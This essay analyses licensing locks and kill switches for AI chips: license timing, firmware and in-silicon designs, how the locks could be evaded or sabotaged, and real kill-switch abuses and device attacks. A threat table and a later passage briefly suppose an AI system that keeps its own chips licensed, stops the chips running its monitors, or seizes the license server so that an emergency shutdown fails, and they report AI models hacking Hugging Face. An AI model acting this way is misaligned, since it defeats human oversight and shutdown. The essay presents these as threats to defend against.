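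Renewing licenses early removes most of the risk that a server outage will stop chips from working. Suppose each of 100,000 chips gets a new 30-day license when its old one has ten days left, and the new license replaces the old. Every chip then has at least ten days left when the server fails, so a three-day outage stops none of them. A 12-day outage would stop only the chips with less than 12 days left. Since the time remaining is spread evenly between ten and 30 days, that is a tenth of the chips, or 10,000. If chips renewed only on expiry, the same outage would stop 40,000.

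Early renewal also slows enforcement. A chip that receives no new license cannot distinguish a broken server from a regulator's refusal to renew, so the ten days that protect an honest owner also give a smuggler at least ten more days of use. Under the 30-day scheme with early renewal, a chip runs for between ten and 30 days after the regulator decides to cut it off, or 20 on average. If chips renewed only on expiry, the average would be 15.

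Shorter licenses can recover the lost speed if chips renew them early as well. The table compares several schemes for 100,000 chips.

| License and renewal | Chips stopped by a three-day outage | Time a chip runs after the regulator refuses to renew | Renewals per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, renewed on expiry | 10,000 | Up to 30 days | 3,333 |
| 30 days, renewed with 10 days left | None | 10 to 30 days | 5,000 |
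| 7 days, renewed on expiry | 42,857 | Up to 7 days | 14,286 |
| 7 days, renewed with 4 days left | None | 4 to 7 days | 33,333 |
| 1 day, renewed on expiry | All 100,000 | Up to 1 day | 100,000 |

The seven-day license renewed with four days left does better than the 30-day license renewed on expiry, because the outage stops no chips and every smuggled chip stops within a week. It needs ten times as many renewals, which hardly matters when servers exchange them automatically but would be a burden for a data center that receives its licenses by courier. Chips on a one-day license would stop during the outage even if renewed early, because none would have more than a day left when it began. Petrie similarly recommends licenses that last for days, to leave time to restore contact by another route.

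A week's delay is easy to accept in export control, but a month's delay could let a whole training run finish. In an emergency, even a week may be too long, so the authority could send disabling orders to every chip it can reach. The rest would stop when their licenses expired.

Owners could undo the benefit of short licenses by hoarding them. A chip with four unused weekly licenses can run for four weeks after the regulator's last approval. To prevent this, Petrie's firmware proposal would make owners prove by attestation that their chips have used up earlier licenses before they get more.

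Existing chips may not have enough memory for many short licenses. To keep owners from using a license twice, the firmware design would record each one in memory that an owner can't rewrite. Petrie guesses that a current chip has only tens or hundreds of bits of this memory to spare. If each license used one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and a working life of five years would need licenses that lasted about 18 days. Renewing every three days would take about 600 bits. A chip without enough memory could instead request a new license each time it started, as in the later hardware design, but it could not then restart without a response from the regulator.

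## How an AI chip could be made to stop working

A signed license works only if something in the chip checks it and stops the chip when the license expires. The check could be in firmware, which might be installed on chips that companies already own, or in circuits that manufacturers build into new chips. The same researcher wrote the most detailed design of each kind.

### A lock in the firmware

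For the 2024 firmware design, Petrie looked for the simplest form of offline licensing that could be delivered as an update. When the owner turns on the chip, it first checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. The firmware then looks for a license in the chip's memory and checks that it names this particular chip and has a higher number than any license the chip has used before. It also checks that the license's allowance is a sensible figure (not negative, for example) and that its signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.

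Suppose chip 4417 has already used license 12. Its owner loads license 13, which the regulator signed for chip 4417. The chip records the number 13, adds the license's allowance to its meter and starts work. If the owner loads license 13 again, the chip rejects it because each new license must have a higher number than the last one recorded. It also rejects license 14 if it was signed for chip 4418. If the owner edited that file to say 4417, the signature would no longer match. A chip with no valid license shows an error message and does no computing.

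The meter then counts down to zero. Petrie measures use in clock ticks because every AI chip can count them and they roughly track time in use, which is easy to write a regulation around. They are a crude measure of the work a chip has done, since a chip that is mostly waiting for data can also use up its license. Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead set the allowance in arithmetic operations, which ties it to the size of a training run. O'Gara and colleagues list other possible measures, including energy and data moved to memory. Using several of these would make cheating harder, because a false reading on one meter would not match the others.

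This basic version uses rising license numbers, rather than a random challenge, to prevent a license from being reused. The chip therefore has to keep an accurate record of the last number it used.

Petrie's scheme needs firmware verification because an owner who could install their own firmware would leave out the licensing. Verification alone isn't enough, since firmware from before the update also carries the manufacturer's signature but has no licensing. Rollback protection blocks this older firmware with a counter that can only go up. If licensing arrives in version 50 and the owner raises the counter to 50, the chip will never start with version 49 again. The counter has to be in secure non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off and which the owner can't rewrite. The same memory holds the chip's identity number and the record of used licenses.

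The H100 appears to have all of these features. Nvidia's product brief lists firmware authentication and rollback protection, and Petrie infers that the chip also has secure memory because rollback protection needs somewhere to store its counter. From this, Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six. In the best case, chips could have the lock within a year.

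Two years later, nobody has publicly demonstrated one. That is only weak evidence against the estimate, because only a chip's manufacturer can sign firmware for it, and Nvidia has shown no sign of wanting to build the lock.

Nvidia could install the update on new chips at the factory, but owners of older chips would have to install it themselves, and its only effect is to let somebody stop their chips. Petrie suggests making installation compulsory, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future exports. These incentives might work on a company that buys its chips openly, but not on a data center in China that already has smuggled chips, because it has no warranty to lose and no hope of an export approval. The update could therefore stop chips that smugglers divert after it is installed, but not the ones in the New York case.

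Petrie also concedes that the design is open to physical attack. Someone with the right equipment might disable the part that halts the chip, or might interfere with the meter, which Petrie calls difficult to prevent in general. A flaw in the firmware could also let an owner avoid the checks, and a chip would stay vulnerable if its owner never installed the manufacturer's fix. Anyone who stole the regulator's or the manufacturer's signing key could defeat the whole system.

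Petrie's defense is that physical attacks may need expensive equipment and may be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. This is a reasonable point about large training runs, which need that many chips. It doesn't apply to a flaw in the firmware, because once somebody has found one, they can use it on other chips with almost no extra effort.

### How long Nvidia's mining limit held

Nvidia has tried to restrict the use of its chips before. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards meant for video games. On February 18, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that Nvidia's next card, the RTX 3060, would detect when it was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and do so at about half speed. The card went on sale a week later.

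The first version of the mining limit failed within three weeks because Nvidia released a driver (the software that lets a computer use the card) that left it out, as Smith (2021) reported on March 16 in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. That May, Nvidia put limits on more of its cards, called Lite Hash Rate cards. By August, the mining company NiceHash had software that restored about 70 percent of full speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022). On May 7, 2022, NiceHash announced that it could restore full speed on every limited card except two models.

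Nvidia reportedly dropped the limit that October. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs* notes that Ethereum had by then switched to a system that doesn't need mining.

Nvidia's improved limit on mining held completely for about three months and partly for about a year. Petrie thinks a license check would be easier to build because it would treat all work alike, whereas Nvidia's limit had to distinguish mining from gaming. But people trying to unlock AI chips would have more to gain than miners did, and some might work for governments. NiceHash's workaround was software that any miner could install, and a way to exploit a flaw in a firmware lock would probably spread the same way.

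The driver mistake is at least as worrying. Rollback protection blocks old firmware, but a chip would accept a new release that accidentally left out the lock, because the release would have a valid signature and a higher version number. Nvidia could fix the mistake the next day, but a smuggler who had kept the faulty release would have no reason to install the fix.

A lock that lasts a year has some value, because it would keep a smuggler from using the chips during the year when they were newest. But it would be a poor basis for a treaty meant to last for decades.

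### Thousands of locks in one chip

The second design builds the lock into the chip's circuits. In 2025, Petrie proposed scattering thousands of small "security blocks" among the computing circuits of each chip. Each block works independently and does its own checking.

When the chip starts, each block generates a random 128-bit number. The chip collects these numbers and sends them to the authority, probably through the owner. If the authority approves, it signs a license for each number and sends the licenses back. Each block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer wired into it, and checks that the license is for the number it just generated. If both checks pass, the block adds to its allowance, which then drops by one for each operation it lets through. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip's work until another license arrives.

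An attacker would have almost no chance of reusing an old license by waiting for its number to come up again. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, with each block renewing twice a day for five years, would use about 36 trillion numbers, and the chance that a new number matches any of them is about one in 10^25. Taking the chip apart wouldn't help a forger much either, because this kind of block stores only a public key, which can check licenses but can't make them.

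Each block also does a small job that the chip needs, which might be doing some of the addition or routing data according to its address. When the allowance runs out, the additions stop or the data go nowhere, and the chip's results are useless. Someone who got past the check in the firmware design would have a fully working chip, but here they would have to get past the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits around them.

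The blocks would take up very little room. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them need at most 400 million, or half a percent of the H100's 80 billion.

Repeating the block lowers an attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attacker has a technique that beats any one block 99.9 percent of the time. The chance of beating all of 1,000 independent blocks would be 0.999^1,000, or about 37 percent. With 10,000 blocks, it would be about one in 22,000. The attacker would also have to start again on the next chip.

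This calculation assumes that the attacker has to beat every block. Petrie states this in the introduction, but writes in the description of the design that an attacker would have to disable "the majority" of them. The same technique would beat a majority almost every time. How many blocks an attacker has to beat depends on how well the chip can work around its own faults. Manufacturers already sell chips with some defective units turned off, so a designer would have to make sure that a chip couldn't keep working with a few blocks stopped.

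The calculation also assumes that the blocks fail independently. If all 10,000 are identical and the design has a flaw, anyone who finds the flaw may be able to defeat every block. Petrie would therefore put several kinds of block in each chip. Some would use a counter instead of random numbers, in case the random number generator is weak. Others would use different types of cryptography, in case quantum computers break one of them.

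One kind of block would use no cryptography. The authority and the block would share a secret list of 10,000 bits, and the block would require 50 of them, chosen at random, before accepting a license. Each license reveals part of the list, so the authority would renew licenses only about once a month. Petrie estimates that someone who had seen five years of licenses would still need about a year of guessing to forge one.

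Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a block. Designers of smartcards and payment terminals have learned that hiding a circuit's secrets from someone who measures its power use takes extra space, power and design effort. The blocks would also be spread across the chip with no protective shell around them. The first problem seems manageable, since blocks twice the size would still take up only 1 percent of an H100. The second is harder to fix. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* avoids it by putting a single guard processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. But all the protection then depends on that one guard, and Ansari points out that nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through the guard.

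Using thousands of blocks also makes an accidental failure more likely. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of jamming shut in a given year, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have about a 1 percent chance of at least one jam that year. That is roughly twice the rate at which the American supercomputing center replaced its chips for all other reasons. Petrie accepts that faulty blocks could stop legitimate work and expects ordinary chip testing to keep the risk down. A designer could also let the chip tolerate a few jammed blocks, but an attacker would then have fewer blocks to defeat.

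### Ten kilobytes and several years

For each renewal, the chip must send out its random numbers, which Petrie estimates take up about 10 kilobytes. That seems low for the larger versions. A 128-bit number takes 16 bytes, so 10 kilobytes would cover about 600 blocks, and 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes.

Either amount is trivial to send over an ordinary network, but sending it is a problem for data centers whose owners have disconnected them to prevent leaks. A file of random numbers looks like encrypted data, so a security officer couldn't tell by looking whether it contained something hidden. Ten kilobytes is far too small for a large AI model, but it is enough for hundreds of encryption keys. The basic firmware design has an advantage here, because the owner only has to send the regulator a list of chip identity numbers.

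The larger obstacle is time. Ansari reports a CNAS estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. A company that began now would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Four years is plausible for the second stage because the stock of chips is growing fast. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued, and every new chip had the lock, chips without it would provide less than 4 percent of the total computing power after four years.

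That might be good enough for export control, since smugglers mostly want the newest chips, but it would be much less reassuring for a treaty halting AI training. The unlocked 4 percent would have as much computing power as all of Nvidia's chips combined had when the first locked one went on sale, and their owners could still train anything that was possible then. The signatories would have to find those chips and guard or destroy them.

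### Stopping or slowing

Both of Petrie's designs stop the chip, while RAND's scheme cuts an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its performance. An owner whose license has lapsed by mistake can then still run diagnostics and perhaps save some work. But a smuggler can also get some use from the chips. Ten thousand chips at 1 percent could do about as much as 100 at full speed, which is too little to train a leading model but enough to run a smaller one for some customers.

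Slowing a chip can disrupt a large training run about as much as stopping it. The chips usually work in step and wait for one another's results, so one chip running at 1 percent of its normal speed can hold up thousands of others. A slowed chip may even cause more trouble than a dead one, which the operator's software can detect and replace with a spare.

Nvidia already sells software that works much like RAND's scheme. It lets customers assign a chip, or a share of one, to a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on a real server. Each virtual machine needs a license. Nvidia's documentation page *Licensing* says a machine that starts without one runs normally for 20 minutes and then slows to "an idle level". A machine that had a license but has lost contact with the license server gets seven days by default before it slows. Either machine returns to full performance as soon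 as it obtains a valid license. The sample output in the documentation comes from an H100.

There is little doubt that a license can slow an AI chip and then restore its speed, or that customers will accept this when the terms are clear. But Nvidia enforces its licenses in software, to collect payment from companies that want to keep doing business with it. This doesn't show that a lock would withstand an owner who had the chip in a laboratory and didn't care about Nvidia's goodwill.

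Under a program called Intel On Demand, Intel sold server processors with some features locked, including circuits that speed up data compression and encryption. Customers could pay to activate these features later. An Intel engineer told HPCwire (2023) that customers could "not pay for something you're not going to use". Customers could also pay more upfront for a processor with everything unlocked.

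RAND and O'Gara and colleagues both cite Intel On Demand as similar to offline licensing. In both cases, some of a chip's features stay locked until someone other than its owner issues a license. But an Intel customer who bought no license still had a working processor and lacked only the extra features. Offline licensing would disable almost everything the chip can do until it received a license, and would do so again whenever a license ran out.

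Intel's program also seems to have failed. The company archived the project's public code on November 10, 2025, according to TechSpot, and its newer Xeon 6 processors don't have the feature. Killian's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* attributes this to customers' dislike of paying extra for parts of a product they had already bought. Intel doesn't seem to have given a reason, so this explanation is a guess, though a likely one. Ansari's April 2026 survey still repeats a description of Intel On Demand as "commercially viable", but the program is better evidence that a manufacturer can build such a lock than that buyers will accept one.

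### Locks that nobody can undo

These locks are all reversible, since the right license restores the chip. A manufacturer could also disable a chip permanently by having it blow its internal fuses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a guard that would wipe its secret keys if it detected tampering, and could also blow fuses.

Petrie's firmware design would respond more mildly, by having the chip discard the rest of its current license if its meters disagreed. An honest owner with a faulty meter would lose a few days' allowance and could ask for more. Wiping the keys is more serious, because the chip can no longer prove its identity. No one could restore it unless the manufacturer had provided a way to install new keys.

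The argument for permanent damage is that an attacker can keep trying to break a reversible lock on the same chip. If a failed attempt destroys the chip, the attacker needs another one to try again. For treaties, Ansari would accept chips that only show signs of tampering, much as seals at nuclear sites show inspectors when someone has interfered with them. That might be enough where inspectors visit, but nobody would be checking a smuggled chip for tampering.

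The argument against it is that people and sensors make mistakes. A sensor might mistake overheating or a clumsy repair for an attack. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a small rate of false alerts could disrupt training in a cluster of thousands of chips. If one chip in 10,000 gave a false alarm each year, a data center with 100,000 chips would lose ten a year, which would probably be tolerable. But a bad batch of sensors or a faulty update would affect many chips at once, and might destroy most of a data center within hours.

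The hypothetical location check described earlier wrongly flagged 9,900 legitimate chips out of a million. If a regulator locked them all and took a week to discover the mistake, their owners would lose 9,900 weeks of chip use, or about 190 years. If the regulator instead destroyed the chips, and each had three years of useful life left, the owners would lose 29,700 years of use, more than 150 times as much.

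Compensation could cover part of this loss if a court ordered it and the manufacturer had replacements to sell, but no judge or regulator could restore the destroyed chips. If the chips were only locked, a successful appeal could get them working again, even if it took a month. A government also gives up some leverage when it destroys a chip, because it could have locked the chip and offered to unlock it in return for a fine or an inspection.

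For these reasons, permanent damage is hard to justify as a response to a failed location check or a missed inspection, where the evidence is often weak and better evidence may arrive within days. It makes more sense when someone cuts into the chip, but only if the sensors that detect this are very reliable.

### What exists and what is still on paper

Ansari sorts 20 ways of governing AI hardware by readiness. Remote disabling, hardware-enforced licensing and off-switches inside the chip are all rated "requires R&D", the category for ideas without a working prototype. Ansari rates the political prospects of remote disabling lower, as "speculative".

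The ratings mostly concern stronger locks, so they don't necessarily contradict Petrie's estimate that a proof of concept would take three months. Ansari gives two ratings to licensing that makes a chip slow down or stop when its authorization lapses. A version built on chips' existing security features is "near-term", meaning that it needs engineering but no fundamental research. A version that could withstand a government that has the chip still needs research. The survey relies on published work, so it would miss anything a company has built privately.

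| Mechanism | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Processor features locked until the buyer pays | Intel sold it and has apparently ended it |
| Slowing unlicensed virtual machines on AI chips | Nvidia sells it, enforced in software |
| Location checks | Nvidia offers them, with no public proof that they resist a cheating owner |
| Offline licensing in firmware | Detailed design, no public prototype |
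| Thousands of security blocks | Detailed design, no public prototype |
| Guard processor in a sealed enclosure | Proposal |
| Fuses that disable an AI chip after tampering | Proposal |

Newer work has developed the proposals more than the prototypes. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents, uses the same idea of a signed license with a budget and an expiry date. People would set the budget over a network and the chip would enforce it locally, so no task would have to wait for the authority to respond. The paper relies on offline licensing as a component but doesn't build it.

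In September 2026, Nvidia introduced Sentry, which can quarantine an AI agent within milliseconds of the agent crossing a security boundary, according to Lacsina in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*. Sentry acts on the agent and doesn't lock the chip.

A more significant change for smuggling came on November 30, 2026, when Nvidia announced that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its data-center chips would have to prove where the chips are. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports that they will have to use Nvidia's Fleet software, which was previously optional. The software can't change how a chip runs, so if a chip failed the check, someone would still have to get it turned off.

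## How attackers could seize or trigger the switch

Even if no smuggler can break the lock, the chip will accept a license or an order from anyone who has the signing key, or who can get the people and computers in charge of the key to use it. Attacking those people and computers may be much easier than attacking thousands of chips one at a time.

Some attackers would want to stop chips that are allowed to run (sabotage), perhaps to hurt the owner or demand a ransom. Others would want to license chips that aren't allowed to run (evasion), such as a smuggled shipment. Export officials worry mostly about evasion, while honest owners worry about sabotage because they gain little from the lock and could lose a lot if somebody used it against them.

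Protecting the signing keys against sabotage can make them easier to steal. The encrypted backups that Petrie recommends, for instance, make it harder for a saboteur to destroy every copy but give a thief more copies to target. Suppose that each site has an independent 1 percent chance each year of losing its copy to a saboteur and a 1 percent chance of losing it to a thief. With five sites instead of one, the chance that saboteurs destroy every copy in the same year falls from 1 percent to one in ten billion, but the chance that a thief gets at least one copy rises from 1 percent to almost 5 percent. Encryption helps because the thief would also need the password, but somebody then has to protect the password as well.

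The same conflict exists inside the chip. Petrie argues that thousands of security blocks reverse the usual odds in computer security, where the defender has to stop every attack and the attacker has to succeed only once. This is true of evasion if the attacker has to beat every block. But if the chip stops working when any block fails, a saboteur has to jam only one. A technique with a 0.1 percent chance of jamming any given block would stop a chip with 10,000 independent blocks more than 99.99 percent of the time.

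### Who might attack, and what they would gain

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists several ways to attack a chip that has a guard processor. Some need access to the chip or its data center, such as physical tampering or secretly joining two clusters that are supposed to be separate. Others can be carried out from elsewhere, such as stealing the keys that authorize the chips or planting a backdoor (a hidden way in) while the chip is being designed or made.

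| Attacker | Sabotage | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Thief with the signing key | Signs disabling orders, if the chips accept them | Signs licenses for smuggled chips |
| Intruder in the control server | Blocks renewals or requests false orders | Adds smuggled chips to the approved list |
| Insider | Misuses real access, out of anger or for money | Approves a smuggler's chips for a bribe |
| Supplier | Builds in a hidden way to stop the chip | Builds in a hidden way around the lock |
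| Hostile state | Disables a rival's data centers in a crisis | Keeps its own smuggled chips running |
| AI system acting against its operators | Stops the chips that run its monitors | Keeps the chips it runs on licensed |

What a thief can do with a stolen key depends on the chips' design. If the chips accept disabling orders, the thief can stop every chip that the orders reach. If they run on expiring licenses and accept no orders, the key is mostly useful for evasion, because the thief can sign extra licenses but can't cancel the ones that honest owners already hold. A saboteur would have to block renewals instead, which gives honest owners some protection against a sudden attack because their chips would keep running until their licenses expired.

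A supplier could do more damage, and it would be harder to find. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a country that compromises the manufacturing process so that its chips can break a treaty's rules while reporting compliance. A few such chips would allow only small violations. A saboteur would instead want the hidden flaw in chips sold to somebody else, and might wait years to use it.

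A hostile government could combine these methods by bribing an insider, pressuring a supplier within its borders and having its own hackers attack the server. It would also be more patient than a criminal, who needs to be paid.

Sastry and colleagues' 2024 warning about AI systems has become easier to take seriously since OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. If an AI system gained control of the license server, it could renew the licenses of the chips that the authority wanted to stop, and an emergency shutdown would fail when people most wanted it.

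### A fired employee in Austin

There is at least one well-documented case of abuse of a purpose-built kill switch. Texas Auto Center, a car dealership in Austin, fitted the cars it sold with a device that could keep them from starting if the buyer fell behind on payments. Washington Examiner's *Disgruntled employee hacks Webtech Plus, remotely disables 100+ cars* describes the device as a small black box under the dashboard that received commands over a pager network. It could block the ignition or sound the horn, but it couldn't stop a moving car.

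In February 2010, customers began calling a car dealership to say that their cars wouldn't start, or that their horns wouldn't stop until they disconnected the battery. The attack affected more than 100 cars, according to *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010), an Associated Press report. Some owners had to pay for tow trucks, and some missed work and lost wages. The dealership first thought the cars had mechanical problems, though its staff had already noticed odd changes in the business records, including the sale of a 2009 vehicle to the dead rapper Tupac Shakur. Someone had also ordered $130,000 of parts and equipment from the company that made the devices used to disable the cars.

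Police traced the activity to the computer of a 20-year-old whom the dealership had fired, and charged the former employee with breach of computer security. They said the commands were sent using a former colleague's password. The trouble ended only when the dealership reset its passwords, according to The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010).

The fired employee sent the commands from the proper system through a valid account, without having to break into the black boxes. Digital signatures would not have stopped the commands, because the system would have signed them. The dealership may have closed the employee's own account, which would explain the use of someone else's password.

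A used-car dealership is a poor guide to how well a government agency would guard its accounts. An agency would probably require more than a password, and might require two people. But it would also have far more staff, contractors and former employees than one dealership, with access to something worth much more than 100 cars. The confusion at the dealership applies most directly, because people who don't expect sabotage will look for ordinary faults first.

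### Viasat's modems

On February 24, 2022, the day of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of Viasat customers' modems without using a kill switch. Viasat is an American satellite internet company whose KA-SAT network served homes and businesses across Europe.

*Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry from NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia (CCDCOE), describes an attack in two phases. Shortly after 3 a.m. UTC, modems in Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay connected. While staff were trying to force the flooding modems offline, others began to drop off the network. From about 4:15, large numbers of modems across much of Europe disconnected over some 45 minutes and didn't try to reconnect.

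Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that an intruder got in through a badly configured VPN appliance, a machine that lets staff connect from outside, and reached the part of the network used to manage the modems. From there the intruder sent "legitimate, targeted management commands" to many modems at once, overwriting data they needed to get online. Viasat found no evidence that the intruder had used or compromised its normal system for updating the modems' software.

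The damage was reversible in principle, since a factory reset would fully restore a modem. Some modems recovered through over-the-air updates, but Viasat decided that replacing many others would be quickest. By March 30 it had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems to distributors. A data center would have much more trouble finding 30,000 spare AI chips in five weeks, so a regulator who calls a lock reversible should have a plan for reversing it on thousands of chips at once.

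AI chips would probably be harder to reach than satellite modems. A modem has to accept commands from its network operator, while a data center can block incoming messages, and a chip that uses offline licenses doesn't need a connection at all. But to disable every connected chip in an emergency, an authority would need something like Viasat's management network, and an intruder who got into it could disable the chips too.

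The attack hit only one part of the network, which served consumers and which another company ran for Viasat. It did not affect Viasat's government customers or the mobile users that Viasat managed directly.

### The routers that never came back

Between October 25 and 27, 2023, an attack disabled a large number of home and small-office routers at a single American internet provider. The Hacker News (2024) gave the widely repeated estimate of more than 600,000 routers across three models, which came from Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the telecommunications company Lumen. Lumen's updated report (2024) instead refers to "hundreds of thousands" of routers and concludes that the attack mainly affected those made by ActionTec. Other models may have disappeared from internet scans because the provider was trying to limit the damage.

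The scans showed that 49 percent of the provider's modems had disappeared. On one day, about 179,000 internet addresses with an ActionTec device dropped out. Customers described a steady red light on the router. The damage was permanent, and support staff told customers they needed a new one. Much of the provider's territory was rural or poorly served, so some people may have lost access to emergency services.

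Lumen has high confidence that somebody deliberately sent the routers a malicious firmware update. It found Chalubo, a common type of malware that gives an attacker remote control of a device. The malware's loader appeared to date from the first morning of the outage. Lumen doesn't know how the attackers got in, though it suspects weak passwords or an exposed administration page. It never recovered the code that did the damage, and it doesn't attribute the attack to any government.

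Part of Lumen's argument is that the failures were confined to one provider but affected more than one model, whereas a manufacturer's faulty update would normally affect one company's models at many providers. The malware is better evidence of an attack, because a provider could accidentally produce the same pattern of failures by sending its own customers a bad update.

The routers had no purpose-built kill switch either. The attackers apparently replaced or corrupted the firmware, which might be possible on any device with updatable firmware if its protections failed. It isn't clear whether they used the provider's own update system. An H100 would be a harder target because it accepts only firmware signed by Nvidia. An attacker would need Nvidia's signing key or a flaw in how the chip checks signatures.

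### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia's blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued in August 2025 that the company's chips should never have a remote kill switch. Chief security officer David Reber Jr. wrote the post, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The White House had just confirmed that it was considering chip tracking, and China was accusing Nvidia of building in backdoors, an accusation covered in Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025).

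Reber mainly argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Good security relies on several layers of protection, so that one flaw can't bring down the whole system. An attacker who found a way into a kill switch built into the hardware could disable the chip despite its other protections, and the owner couldn't remove the flaw. Reber calls this "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compares it to buying a car when "the dealership keeps a remote control for the parking brake", which is very similar to what Texas Auto Center's customers had bought.

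The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington group that opposes the Chip Security Act, adds that America and its allies would use the same chips as everyone else. A flaw that let an enemy's hackers disable smuggled chips in China would also let them disable chips in American hospitals or power companies. Older chips might keep the flaw for years after newer ones were fixed.

To support its argument, the post lists many places that use Nvidia's chips, including CT scanners and air-traffic radar. The list somewhat exaggerates the danger, because most proposals for locks cover only data-center chips. But hospitals and airports also rent computing from data centers, and many of them wouldn't know which chips they depended on.

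### What was wrong with the Clipper chip

Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993. It encrypted phone calls strongly but gave the police a way to listen. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), Matt Blaze explains how the chip worked and how it failed. He found the flaw while he was a researcher at AT&T, the only company to build a full product around the chip.

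Each call had its own temporary key. The chip encrypted a copy of that key with a second key unique to the chip, and sent the encrypted copy with the call in a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Two government agencies each held half of every chip's unique key. To listen to a call, the police had to intercept the block, find the chip's serial number in it and get both halves from the agencies. They could then recover the temporary key and decrypt the call.

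To stop people from leaving the block out, the receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it had received a valid one. But it could check a block only by its 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the rest of the data. There are 65,536 possible 16-bit numbers, so a random block had a one-in-65,536 chance of passing. Blaze used the chip to try random blocks until one passed. That block was useless to the police, and the callers still had the government's strong encryption.

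The flaw helped people evade the wiretap but did not let outsiders listen to calls. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes it as allowing "unauthorized access through this very backdoor", which doesn't match Blaze's account. Reber says the flaws could let malicious parties tamper with the software, which is too vague to be much help. NIST (1994), the government's standards agency, replied to Blaze that the design had still met its basic objective of giving users secure communications while allowing lawful wiretaps, which was true as long as users didn't exploit the flaw to evade wiretaps.

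For AI chips, Clipper is therefore a better warning about evasion than about sabotage. It shows that a government can design a control in secret, with expert help, and overlook a simple way around it. That mistake, a checksum short enough to guess, would be easy to avoid today. A 64-bit checksum would have taken about 280 trillion times as many attempts, and a modern digital signature is harder still to forge.

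Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed even without the flaw. It needed special hardware just as encryption in software was becoming almost free. It also needed a growing database of keys, which would have been a very attractive target for eavesdroppers. Most chip locks wouldn't need such a database, but Petrie's block without cryptography would, because the authority would have to keep a copy of every block's secret list. Somebody who stole those copies could forge licenses for all the blocks.

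### The replies to Nvidia

One reply to Nvidia is that it already has much of the power it warns about. Its chips accept any firmware with its signature, so Nvidia, or anyone who stole its signing key, could issue an update that disabled them. Petrie's firmware lock also relies on Nvidia's authority to sign firmware.

Manufacturers can already stop chips through updates, so a kill switch wouldn't introduce a completely new danger, but it would give owners less control. An owner can refuse an update, or try it on ten machines before installing it on ten thousand, and would have no such choice with a chip that needs a license every week. A lock would also add a second key that could stop the chip, held by a regulator, so owners would have to trust the regulator as well as the manufacturer.

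Supporters of the Chip Security Act also object to the word "backdoor". CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out that a backdoor is hidden and undocumented, whereas everyone would know about the location checks that the bill requires. Openness helps with trust and lets outside researchers look for flaws before attackers find them, but it doesn't make a system secure by itself. Knowing about its black boxes didn't help the dealership in Austin protect its customers.

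Verifying a chip's location doesn't disable the chip. The bill says it doesn't require any mechanism that would hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". As drafted, it would let companies comply through inspections, their own attestations or location signals. In November 2026, it was one of three chip-security bills that might be added to the Senate's annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America.

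The bill told officials to study ways of modifying the function of smuggled chips, but it didn't require manufacturers to build them in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy therefore went too far when it argued that manufacturers would "in effect" be installing a kill switch. Still, it's reasonable to expect that some officials who can locate a smuggled chip will later ask for a way to disable it.

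The distinction between locating a chip and disabling it is a good defense of the bill, but it doesn't support a lock. The Action Fund quotes Nvidia's slogan against backdoors, kill switches and spyware, and replies that it doesn't want those either. It also lists three ways location checks differ from the Clipper chip: they need no new hardware, they can't read anyone's data, and companies would run them openly. A lock like Petrie's, with its thousands of blocks, would need new hardware, and a government might well control it.

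Nvidia has since changed its position on location tracking but not on remote locks. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that the company had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He also promised stronger security and said that the chief security officer would now report directly to him.

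Nvidia's objection holds for any design in which one key can stop chips everywhere. Putting 10,000 blocks in each chip doesn't change this if they all trust the same authority. Imperfect security is a bigger problem for sabotage than for evasion. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which supports licensing AI chips, concedes that such measures are "not intended to achieve perfect security" and are meant to reduce the number of working smuggled chips. If smugglers got around the lock on one chip in ten, the lock would still stop the other nine. But one successful act of sabotage could stop a country's data centers, even if nine earlier attempts had failed.

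### Keeping the key offline

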